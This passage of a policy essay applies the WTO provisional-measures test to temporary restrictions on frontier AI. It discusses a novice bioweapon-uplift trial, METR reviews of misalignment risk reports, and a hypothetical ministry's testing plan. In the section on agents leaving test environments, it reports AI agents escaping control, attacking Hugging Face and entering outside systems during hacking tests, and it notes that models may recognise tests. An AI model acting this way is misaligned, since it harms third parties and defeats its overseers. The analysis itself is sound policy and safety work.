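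Niu made one change, replacing insufficient scientific evidence as the trigger with "scientific uncertainty", or a "lack of full scientific certainty". This matches the best-known statement of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. It also abandons the distinction between insufficient evidence and uncertainty, which decided much of *Japan–Apples*. Niu had explained earlier in the paper that the Appellate Body does not treat uncertainty as a ground for using Article 5.7, but set the distinction aside in a footnote as not essential to the proposal.

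### What the new trigger gives up

The distinction determines when a temporary measure has to end. Suppose a government suspends the release of a model because nobody can say whether it would help an untrained person make a poison. After a year of trials, researchers have enough evidence to rate the added danger as low, though they cannot rule it out. Under the treaty's trigger, an adequate assessment is now possible, so the provisional stage is over and the government must justify the restriction on the basis of that assessment or lift it. Under Niu's trigger, the government could keep the suspension because it still lacks full certainty. The third outcome of Niu's review could therefore repeat indefinitely.

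Winickoff and colleagues argued in 2005 that whether evidence is reliable and conclusive depends partly on the values of the community facing the risk. Niu objected that governments could then easily justify provisional measures by calling the evidence unreliable or inconclusive. A trigger based on uncertainty would make such measures even easier to justify.

Unlike Niu's version, the Rio Declaration applies only to "threats of serious or irreversible damage" and calls for cost-effective measures. Article 5.7 has no severity threshold, but its trigger is stricter. Niu combines Rio's looser trigger with the conditions of Article 5.7, leaving out both Rio's severity threshold and Article 5.7's stricter trigger. A government that prefers "scientific uncertainty" as the trigger should at least add the requirement of serious or irreversible harm.

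### Whether to borrow a trade test at all

Niu's claim that experience shows the test to be workable is doubtful, because no measure had passed it in the disputes decided by 2007. Accepting a rule for fruit and meat also doesn't commit a country to accepting it for software.

A deeper objection is that the test exists to catch disguised protectionism. Foreign exporters cannot vote in the country that shuts them out, so it makes sense for an outside tribunal to demand evidence. A domestic limit on AI training falls mainly on local companies and users, who can lobby or go to court. The test also guards only against unjustified restrictions. A government does not breach Article 5.7 by failing to act against a real danger, but a safety law has to take that failure seriously too.

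If a training limit doesn't restrict trade, no foreign government has a reason to complain at the WTO, so domestic courts or the legislature would have to enforce the test by checking whether the research and the review had taken place.

These are good reasons not to copy the test unchanged, but the duties to research and review do not depend on its trade purpose. Any temporary safety law can outlast the reasons for it, and a government that has stopped looking for evidence will not notice. The original trigger, insufficient scientific evidence, is worth keeping for the same reason, since new evidence can end the provisional stage.

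## Whether the evidence on frontier AI would meet the first two conditions

A government that used Article 5.7 as a model for a temporary AI restriction would have to show that the evidence is too weak for a risk assessment but still points to a danger. Whether it could show both depends on the danger. Two common arguments for restricting frontier AI are that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and that people could lose control of a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

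The closest match in Annex A is the definition of risk assessment for pests and diseases, which requires an estimate of likelihood. The definition for food is looser, so using it would make an assessment easier to complete and the first condition harder to meet. Under either definition, "the risk from AI" is too broad to assess. An assessor could ask a narrower question, such as how much more likely an untrained person is to produce a dangerous virus with a current model's help, and how much each possible restriction would reduce that likelihood.

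### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of that question directly. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Neither group received training in laboratory techniques. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

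The tasks imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

This result is inconclusive. The ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Success was rarer than the researchers had planned for (40.4% and 18.8% in the two groups), which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

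The other results suggest that the models may have helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the model group finished about six days sooner. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

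An assessor could use these figures to say that mid-2025 models probably gave novices modest help with laboratory work. That is an estimate of likelihood, but only for one stage of the pathway. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the steps as separate exercises. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill in using them keep changing. The evidence in *Japan–Apples* stayed relevant because ripe apples have changed little since 1990, whereas a trial of last year's models is much weaker evidence about this year's.

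Other public evidence shows that models might help people make such weapons, but does not estimate how likely this is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by a large international group of experts, notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make these weapons. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further in October 2026. He wrote, in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" (tests of how much a model helps) and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons.

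A ministry should ask for those trial results before it claims that the evidence is insufficient, because data it never requested are a weak basis for that claim. If the trials are as sound as Hong's and cover recent models, they might allow an assessment, and its findings might be worrying. Until someone outside the company can examine them, the public evidence on current models is probably too weak to estimate how likely a novice is to succeed. It is weaker still for trained biologists, whom the trial did not study.

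### Agents that left their test environments

The evidence on loss of control comes mainly from accidents. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two outside research firms published their findings in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One of the firms, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

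Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a smaller incident in which the total number of runs is better documented. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

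Anthropic also found four incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly connected them to the internet, while telling the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, of which a first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review. That search found all four incidents and nothing else as serious.

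Neither figure is the probability that people irreversibly lose control of a model. Nine in 43, or 21%, is the rate at which one model overstepped when it had a hacking task, a live connection and no safeguards. Four in 481 million is not a general rate either, because in most of those transcripts the model had no obvious chance to reach the internet.

For that to happen, an agent that overreached would also have to keep its access, avoid detection or resist being shut down, and be capable enough to do lasting damage. METR (2026) found in its June progress report that agents routinely overreached on hard tasks, but it knew of no egregious bid for long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Bengio and colleagues had concluded in February that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control. So only the early steps of the pathway are well documented. Researchers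 studying fire blight could try to infect trees from contaminated apples, and those attempts failed. Nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment with frontier AI, except in simulations that a model may recognise as simulations.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claims

Developers have nevertheless tried to assess the whole pathway. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its misalignment section on eight claims, several of them stated as likelihoods. It rates severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone undetected as "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" in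 the previous report to "low".

METR reviewed the section in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave a best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or Anthropic's training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

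METR describes its review as relatively lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR's other reviews of Anthropic in 2026 follow a similar pattern. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, and found several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. By November the reviewers had much fuller access, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning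 threshold. The reviewers kept accepting the rating while doubting the case for it, and it is open to argument whether their acceptance or their doubts count for more under condition one.

### Missing, disputed or already assessed

One position is that the first condition is met because the evidence is missing. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation but writes in a personal capacity, makes the best case for it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss of control "nascent" and sees no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safe or only taught them to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks the companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

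The WTO rulings support much of this. In *Japan–Apples*, the Appellate Body accepted that evidence can be insufficient even after extensive research if the research has not produced reliable or conclusive results. A 186-page report full of test scores is insufficient for the same reason if nobody knows whether the tests work. That doubt is about the method, like Dr De Brabander's doubt about the old hormone data.

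Another of Cotra's arguments would be less likely to persuade a panel. She thinks nobody can confidently bound the risk even over a few months, because AI that improves itself might suddenly become capable of overpowering governments. She calls this uncertainty "hard-to-reduce". It seems similar to Korea's fear of another nuclear accident, which the panel in that case treated as permanent uncertainty, in a finding without legal effect. A government would be safer arguing that the tests are unreliable, because researchers can improve a test.

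Others would say that the experts simply disagree, and scientific controversy alone does not make evidence insufficient. The experts do disagree about the summer's incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how safety researchers treated them as a crisis of alignment, while security professionals blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions. They agree with the security professionals on the main cause and note that the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents involving its models to both failed operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

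But the rule on controversy depends on a government being able to pick one of the competing assessments and rely on it. Here the two camps mostly disagree about causes and remedies. Neither the essay nor the safety researchers it answers estimate how likely agents are to escape control permanently, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody can yet be certain how agents will change the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. The disagreement between the camps does not show that an assessment is possible. A complaining government would need to produce one, which brings in the third position.

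On that view, developers' risk reports are risk assessments, so the ordinary rules should apply. The argument has some force, because a risk assessment may be qualitative and "very unlikely" is a qualitative estimate. Anthropic's report divides the danger into specific pathways and considers how the company's controls would affect them, which is more than Japan's risk assessment for apples did. Outside reviewers reached the same overall rating.

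Under the ruling in *US–Continued Suspension*, an existing assessment is evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that an assessment is possible. METR's criticisms could outweigh it because they come from a respected source and concern whether the method would have detected the danger. A company assessing its own product also has a more direct conflict of interest than the two compromised experts in the hormones dispute.

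Secrecy makes the conflict harder to correct. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has instead begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. This may eventually produce assessments that outsiders have reason to trust, but they would cover only one company. The closest thing to an industry-wide study is METR's pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single month.

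The biological side of Anthropic's report shows how an assessment can be flawed without its readers knowing. According to the blog commentary, the company revised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its filters. Earlier readers of the rating could not have known about the gap.

For models already in use by mid-2026, the third position is probably the best on loss of control. METR was able to judge the risk low, and a panel might well accept that as a rough assessment despite its reservations. For more capable models, the evidence looks insufficient. METR's rating rested mainly on what the July models could not do, so it does not automatically apply to models that can do more. A government would therefore have a much stronger claim under condition one for restricting the next generation of models than for withdrawing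 the present one.

Even if the reports were treated as assessments, a government could still impose a restriction. If its chosen level of protection does not permit even a "low" risk of catastrophe, it could rely on the report itself to justify an ordinary measure and would not need the provisional route.

### Which restrictions the findings would support

The second condition requires some sign of danger and a rational link between that sign and the measure. Plenty of information about frontier AI is available, but each finding supports a fairly narrow measure.

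| Finding | Restriction it could support | Restriction it would not support |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with models got further in laboratory work (Hong and colleagues) | Mandatory filters on laboratory advice about dangerous viruses | A halt to all training of large models |
| A model overstepped in nine of 43 hacking tests (Anthropic) | A rule that hacking tests run on isolated networks | A ban on releasing models with working safeguards |
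| About 700 agents attacked an outside company (Washington Examiner) | Live monitoring of large groups of agents, with power to stop them | A ban on chatbots that cannot act on other systems |
| Risk was low mainly because capabilities were limited (Jurkovic and colleagues) | A temporary limit on training more capable models | Withdrawal of models already in use |

A ban on public release is poorly suited to the incidents. They occurred while companies and a government institute were testing the agents, so similar incidents could happen with the ban in force. Like the ban on bottled lemon juice in the grey ring example, it would leave the suspected route open. Testing agents on an isolated network would address that route directly, and the UK institute has already stopped enabling internet access by default.

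The biology findings would more easily support a restriction on release, because a model can help novices only if they have access to it. But the trial tested models without safety filters. It gives a government reason to require filters, or to restrict models whose filters anyone can remove, but it did not test whether filtered models are dangerous. Developers' statement that they "could not exclude" a risk is weaker support than the trial, since a lack of reassurance is not itself evidence of danger.

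A limit on training is the measure most often proposed and the hardest to justify. The incidents alone do not support it, because better-secured tests would have prevented most of the damage. The case for a limit depends on METR's October finding. If limited capability was the main reason the risk was low, then training a more capable model removes the main protection, and the summer's incidents give some idea of how such a model might behave. This is an inference, but an outsider can follow and check it, which is roughly all that condition two requires. A complainant would reply, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, that money spent on controlling agents would do more good than money spent on alignment, and that known controls would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Under the SPS Agreement, that objection would fall under Article 5.6, on less restrictive alternatives, and would not show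 that the information fails to support a limit.

### How much evidence to demand before acting

Researchers and lobbyists have argued about the same threshold without reference to trade law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called for AI policy based on evidence, "not existential angst". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) respond that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. They compare the demand for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s, and propose 15 regulatory goals to help governments find and study the risks.

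The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because tobacco companies were disputing evidence that already showed serious harm, whereas much of the evidence on catastrophic AI risk does not exist yet. Still, the companies that would bear the cost of a restriction also hold most of the data, and if a government has to prove the danger first, they benefit from not investigating it. Unlike a general demand for evidence, Article 5.7 lets the government act on a sign of danger and then makes it responsible for the research.

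The opposing camp is closer to this than its slogan suggests. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), published in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues want policy to generate evidence as well as follow it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading machine-learning conference lead the effort to agree on what the evidence shows. That would help a panel distinguish a real dispute from a lack of data, though a consensus statement cannot replace experiments that have not been run.

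Critics of precaution object to early action, or at least to applying it broadly. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warns that the precautionary principle can distort priorities, justify protectionism and stifle innovation. It argues for rules for specific applications because frameworks designed for older kinds of AI may not suit models such as ChatGPT. The second condition partly answers this objection by tying each restriction to a particular finding, and the incidents of 2026 would support specific rules about testing agents better than a general licence to regulate. But rules written for applications would have missed those incidents, because nobody had deployed the agents in an application when they reached the internet.

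## Designing a temporary AI restriction around research and review

Suppose, as an invented example, that a country's technology ministry bans the release of any AI model with a time horizon above 40 hours from 1 February 2027 to 31 January 2028, while it finds out how dangerous such models are. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the best public models at up to 27 hours, so they would stay on sale. Developers could keep training larger models and using them internally, so accidents during testing would need a separate rule.

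If the ministry modeled its temporary restriction on conditions three and four, it would have to start on the first day to look for evidence about the risk that prompted it, and review the restriction within a reasonable period.

### The ministry's file

The ministry treats website chatbots, downloadable models, and agents that act on other computer systems as separate forms of release, because each raises a different worry.

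| Form of release | Missing evidence | Study | Who runs it | Access needed | Dates in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Whether a held model with its safety filters on helps novices in a laboratory more than public models do | A randomised trial in which 250 novices try to grow cells, using either a held model or a public one | The national AI safety institute and three universities | The held model as the developer would sell it, and the developer's own trial results | Recruitment from 1 February, laboratory work from April to June, results on 15 July |
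| Downloads | How cheaply someone could remove the filters | Two teams with $20,000 each try to remove them | Security firms that the ministry chooses and pays | A full copy of the model on secured government computers | 1 February to 15 April, then within four weeks for each new model |
| Agents | How often agents exceed their instructions on ordinary jobs, and whether monitors stop them in time | Agents do 5,000 long jobs on an isolated imitation of a company's network | The national AI safety institute | The agent, its monitors and complete logs | 1 March to 15 July, then again for each new model |

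Before the studies start, the ministry writes down what each result would do to the hold.

| Study | Result that lifts the hold | Result that keeps it | Result that tightens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | The trial rules out a rise of 15 percentage points in success, so chat access opens. | The trial rules out neither a 15-point rise nor no rise at all. | The trial shows a clear rise, so developers must also strengthen the filters on models just below the threshold. |
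| Filter removal | Both teams fail, so people may download that model. | One team succeeds. | Both teams succeed, so the download ban extends to models just below the threshold until someone has tested them. |
| Agents | The monitors stop every harmful action, so a limited number of customers get access. | The monitors miss between one and ten harmful actions. | The monitors miss more than ten, so developers must also isolate the agents they use internally. |

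### Whether the studies answer the right questions

In the novice trial, the comparison group uses public models because the hold leaves those models available. Hong's comparison group had only the internet, so that study measured how much AI helps in general. The ministry needs to know what its restriction changes, just as Japan needed to know whether fumigation worked equally well on different varieties of a fruit.

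The trial also has to be large enough to give an answer. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the success rates in the two groups, a standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

A trial would need about 410 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 5.2% completion rate in Hong's model group, at the usual 5% significance level. Growing cells was much easier, with a 68.8% success rate, and detecting a 15-point rise in that rate with the same power would take only about 122 people per group. The ministry therefore uses cell growth as its main measure. But growing cells is only an early step towards making a virus, so a reassuring result would leave the later steps untested. The trial should record those too, even though it is too small to give conclusive results on them.

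The filter study is the quickest of the three and needs no volunteers, so the ministry would have no good excuse for starting it late. It is relevant because a filter protects nobody once people can remove it from their own copy. The budget is $20,000, so if both teams fail, the ministry would learn that removing the filters is hard for a small group but little about what a hostile government could do.

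If the monitors in the agent study miss nothing in 5,000 jobs, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%. A service that ran a million similar jobs a day could still produce up to 600 failures daily. A good result therefore opens access to only a limited number of customers at first. The monitors would keep running while those customers used the agents, which would provide a much larger sample.

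### Staff and access

A release restriction binds only as far as the testing agency can keep up with new models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing body. It adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The White House's SI Force has instead given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An auditor hired by a developer can do honest work, but the developer has little reason to ask whether the hold itself is justified. In the invented example, the ministry chooses the questions and funds the work to answer them.

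Voluntary access can also leave outsiders unable to check a conclusion. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff saw internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, particularly if the restriction exists because models are improving quickly.

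The order should therefore give the ministry's scientists, and any court that reviews the hold, access to all the evidence. The public version can leave out sensitive details, but it should list what is missing and which conclusions depend on it. METR did much the same when it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

### How quickly the answers go out of date

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the best models' horizons would grow from 27 hours to about two working weeks of skilled labour after six months (roughly a threefold rise), seven weeks after a year (tenfold) and five months after a year and a half (32-fold).

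The pace may slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an earlier update, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. A 3.6-month doubling time still amounts to about tenfold growth a year. If growth fell back to threefold a year, a 12-month hold would cover about as much change as six months at the current pace.

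A longer horizon is also an imperfect measure of danger. The tasks are mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check, and a model with a horizon ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as helpful to someone making a virus. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. The ministry can use the horizon to decide which models to test and when, but not whether they are dangerous.

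A single review at the end of the year would therefore come too late. By then, the models awaiting release might have ten times the horizon of those the ministry had in mind when it wrote the hold. With a review every three months, horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.8 between reviews. The ministry sets reviews for 1 May, 1 August and 1 November, and a final decision for 15 January 2028. The May review considers the filter results, the August review considers the other two studies, and the November review considers repeat tests on newer models. The ministry holds an extra review whenever a developer reports a model with twice the horizon of the last one tested.

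Even on this schedule, the results would lag behind the newest models. The novice trial would start in April with the best model available at the time and report in mid-July. By then, the horizons of the newest held models could have doubled. A good result should therefore allow the release of only the model the novices used and others no more capable, while newer models wait for their own tests.

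### Why the research does not speed up with the models

Better models would not make cells grow faster, and the ministry would still have to recruit people, obtain ethical approval and equip the laboratories before a trial could begin. Better models could save time in the filter and agent studies by helping to read agents' logs or analyse results, but they would help much less with a trial that depends on people doing laboratory work by hand.

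Models also seem to be weak at deciding what to test, a part of the work that the ministry needs most. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article says that developers have improved models mainly in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. Training a model to choose a good research direction is harder because nobody finds out quickly whether the choice was right.

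Faster progress can add to the work, because each new model may need another round of tests. The ministry can prepare by writing reusable methods and keeping volunteers and laboratories on call. Rapid progress gives the ministry a reason to start at once and read the results promptly, but condition four does not require it to finish a three-month experiment in one month.

### How a well-funded hold could still fail

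The ministry could spend its whole budget on AI research and learn nothing about whether to keep or change the hold. For example, it could fund ten university centres for trustworthy AI that produce good papers on biased hiring software and on how models store facts, but never test a held model. For each project, the ministry should ask which results would change the hold. If none would, the project may still be worth funding, but it does not count as seeking the missing information.

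A restriction can also take away the models that researchers need. In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced their removal from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Outside researchers who used public access would have lost it too. An exemption for approved researchers would avoid this, and it could build on an executive order from the same month. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the order told agencies to design a voluntary scheme that gives the government and "trusted partners" access to models before release so that they can find and fix vulnerabilities.

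A limit on training creates a harder problem for research, because the more capable models would not exist. Researchers could study existing models of different sizes and predict what a larger one would do, but they could not check the prediction. A government could let one secured project train a model beyond the limit for study. Supporters of the limit might reasonably object that this would create the model they wanted to prevent.

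Automatic renewal would let the ministry keep the hold without reading any results, so in the example the hold ends on 31 January 2028 unless the ministry publishes a finding on each study and explains what it will do next. With a fixed end date, however, a company could avoid the tests altogether by withholding its model until December. The order should therefore extend the hold on that company's models by as long as the company withholds access.

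Finally, a government might promise to lift a restriction once a condition is met, but put nobody in charge of meeting it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. It assigns no one to run the experiments, ask the scientists or measure public support. That may be acceptable in a short public appeal, but a law with the same wording could stay in force indefinitely because nobody did the work. To make the scientific condition workable, a government would have to name the body that judges consensus, the claims it will judge, the studies it needs and the date of its first vote.

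Even then, consensus is a doubtful test for ending the ban, because a few determined dissenters could keep it in place despite good evidence, and a confident majority could end it on weak evidence. A result that independent teams can repeat would be a better condition.

### Gaps that nobody can close in a year

Some of the most important questions will still be open in January 2028. The agent study can show how agents behave on an isolated network, but an agent that recognises the test may behave differently outside it. The study's 5,000 jobs also cannot show what would happen if millions of agents worked together for years. Critics of the hold could say that the ministry knew this from the start and has disguised a permanent ban as a temporary one. Supporters could say that releasing the models after a year would be reckless.

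The danger may also arrive before the research is finished. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes what he calls a naive extrapolation from METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. The extrapolation suggests that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, could be less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit bottlenecks. But if the extrapolation holds, a study that begins in spring and reports in summer may describe models that no longer matter much.

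The best reply to the critics is that condition three does not require complete answers. The ministry can learn within months whether people can strip filters from a downloaded copy, even if it never learns what hidden goals a future model might have. It can then release the safer products and keep the hold on the rest. If an agent seems to recognise that it is being tested, the next step could be to vary the setting and see whether its behaviour changes. A ministry that names such a step each time it renews the hold still meets condition three.

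This reply fails once nobody can suggest a useful next step. The ministry should then stop calling the measure provisional. It could write the best qualitative risk assessment available and ask the legislature for an ordinary law that states openly how much risk the country will accept. For a danger that could kill many people, the hold should stay in place while the legislature decides, subject to a fixed deadline. Keeping the hold in place during that time is an AI policy choice that goes beyond the WTO rulings.

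### American bills and temporary blocks

The American proposals of late 2026 would give officials strong powers to stop a model, but their sponsors have said less about how a stop would end. Three members of the House of Representatives outlined the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs promised emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", but the announcement gives no maximum length for a stop and no duty to study the danger or review the order.

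The discussion draft that followed does more to produce evidence. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. CAISI could also enforce limits on how fast capabilities grow. But the Commerce Secretary's power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a model without having the new evaluators to check whether the stop was still needed. At the current pace, time horizons would grow 32-fold in those 18 months.

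Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model and independent organisations do the checking. The government would review models often, but only to decide whether each one could be released. It could process applications for years without asking whether the licence requirement was still necessary. Japan likewise tested one variety of fruit after another without asking whether its testing requirement was still necessary.

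The AI Kill Switch Act has a narrower purpose. It would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to take emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, as the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) explains. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a website for risk managers, criticises the SAFE AI outline and a similar Californian proposal because neither makes clear what evidence would establish an emergency. Without a clear standard of evidence, officials will also find it hard to tell when a shutdown is no longer justified.

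Another federal draft bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and then end the centre's authorities, according to Roll Call. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that most of the bill's other major provisions expire as well. An expiry date can force Congress to review the law, but if the testing body loses its powers on the same day, Congress may have no current evidence for that review. A government should keep its researchers at work for some time after a restriction ends, partly to learn whether lifting it was a mistake.

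HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the voluntary framework already operating in the United States allows for government reviews of up to 30 days, during which time horizons would grow by about a fifth. That may be long enough to look for software vulnerabilities, but it is far too short for a laboratory trial with volunteers. The administration had not published the framework by October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), so outsiders could not tell which result would allow a release.

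The June block on Anthropic's models had the same weakness. Lawfare describes a dispute that both sides wanted to resolve quickly, which suggests that ending it depended on negotiation. The government reportedly did not plan to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a critic who called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suspected that the real cause was a feud with the company. That suspicion would have been much easier to test if the government had published a file identifying the gap in the evidence and the result that would end the block.

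### The EU's powers and national blocks

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The Commission may first evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and demand access to it, including its source code. These powers would support most of the studies in the invented file. But the Act does not require the Commission to evaluate a model, and it sets no timetable for reviewing a particular restriction.

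The Act's review clauses concern the law itself. The Commission must check each year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and must report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. Even the yearly check would be slow for a frontier model if horizons grow tenfold between checks.

National authorities in the EU can also take "provisional measures" under the Act against a risky AI system. If neither the Commission nor another national authority objects within three months, the Act treats the measure as justified. This is nearly the reverse of Article 5.7, because the measure's legal position becomes stronger if nobody reviews it.

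Blocks on individual chatbots have ended sooner, mostly because regulators knew what changes they wanted. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy and children's access. In April it gave OpenAI a list of required changes, most due by the end of the month, and the service returned on 28 April. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked xAI's chatbot Grok after people used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Both countries restored access within about a month, after xAI promised safeguards.

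These blocks needed little research because the harm was already visible and the question was whether the company had fixed it. A hold on frontier models concerns harm that may never have happened, so a company's promise is not enough to decide whether to lift it. The Italian order is still a good example of how to end a restriction, since it specified what the company had to do and by when.

### Whether the hold should have an end date

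Supporters of a pause disagree about this. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, declined to sign. He wrote in *Time* that the letter asked for too little and that a moratorium should be worldwide and have no end date.

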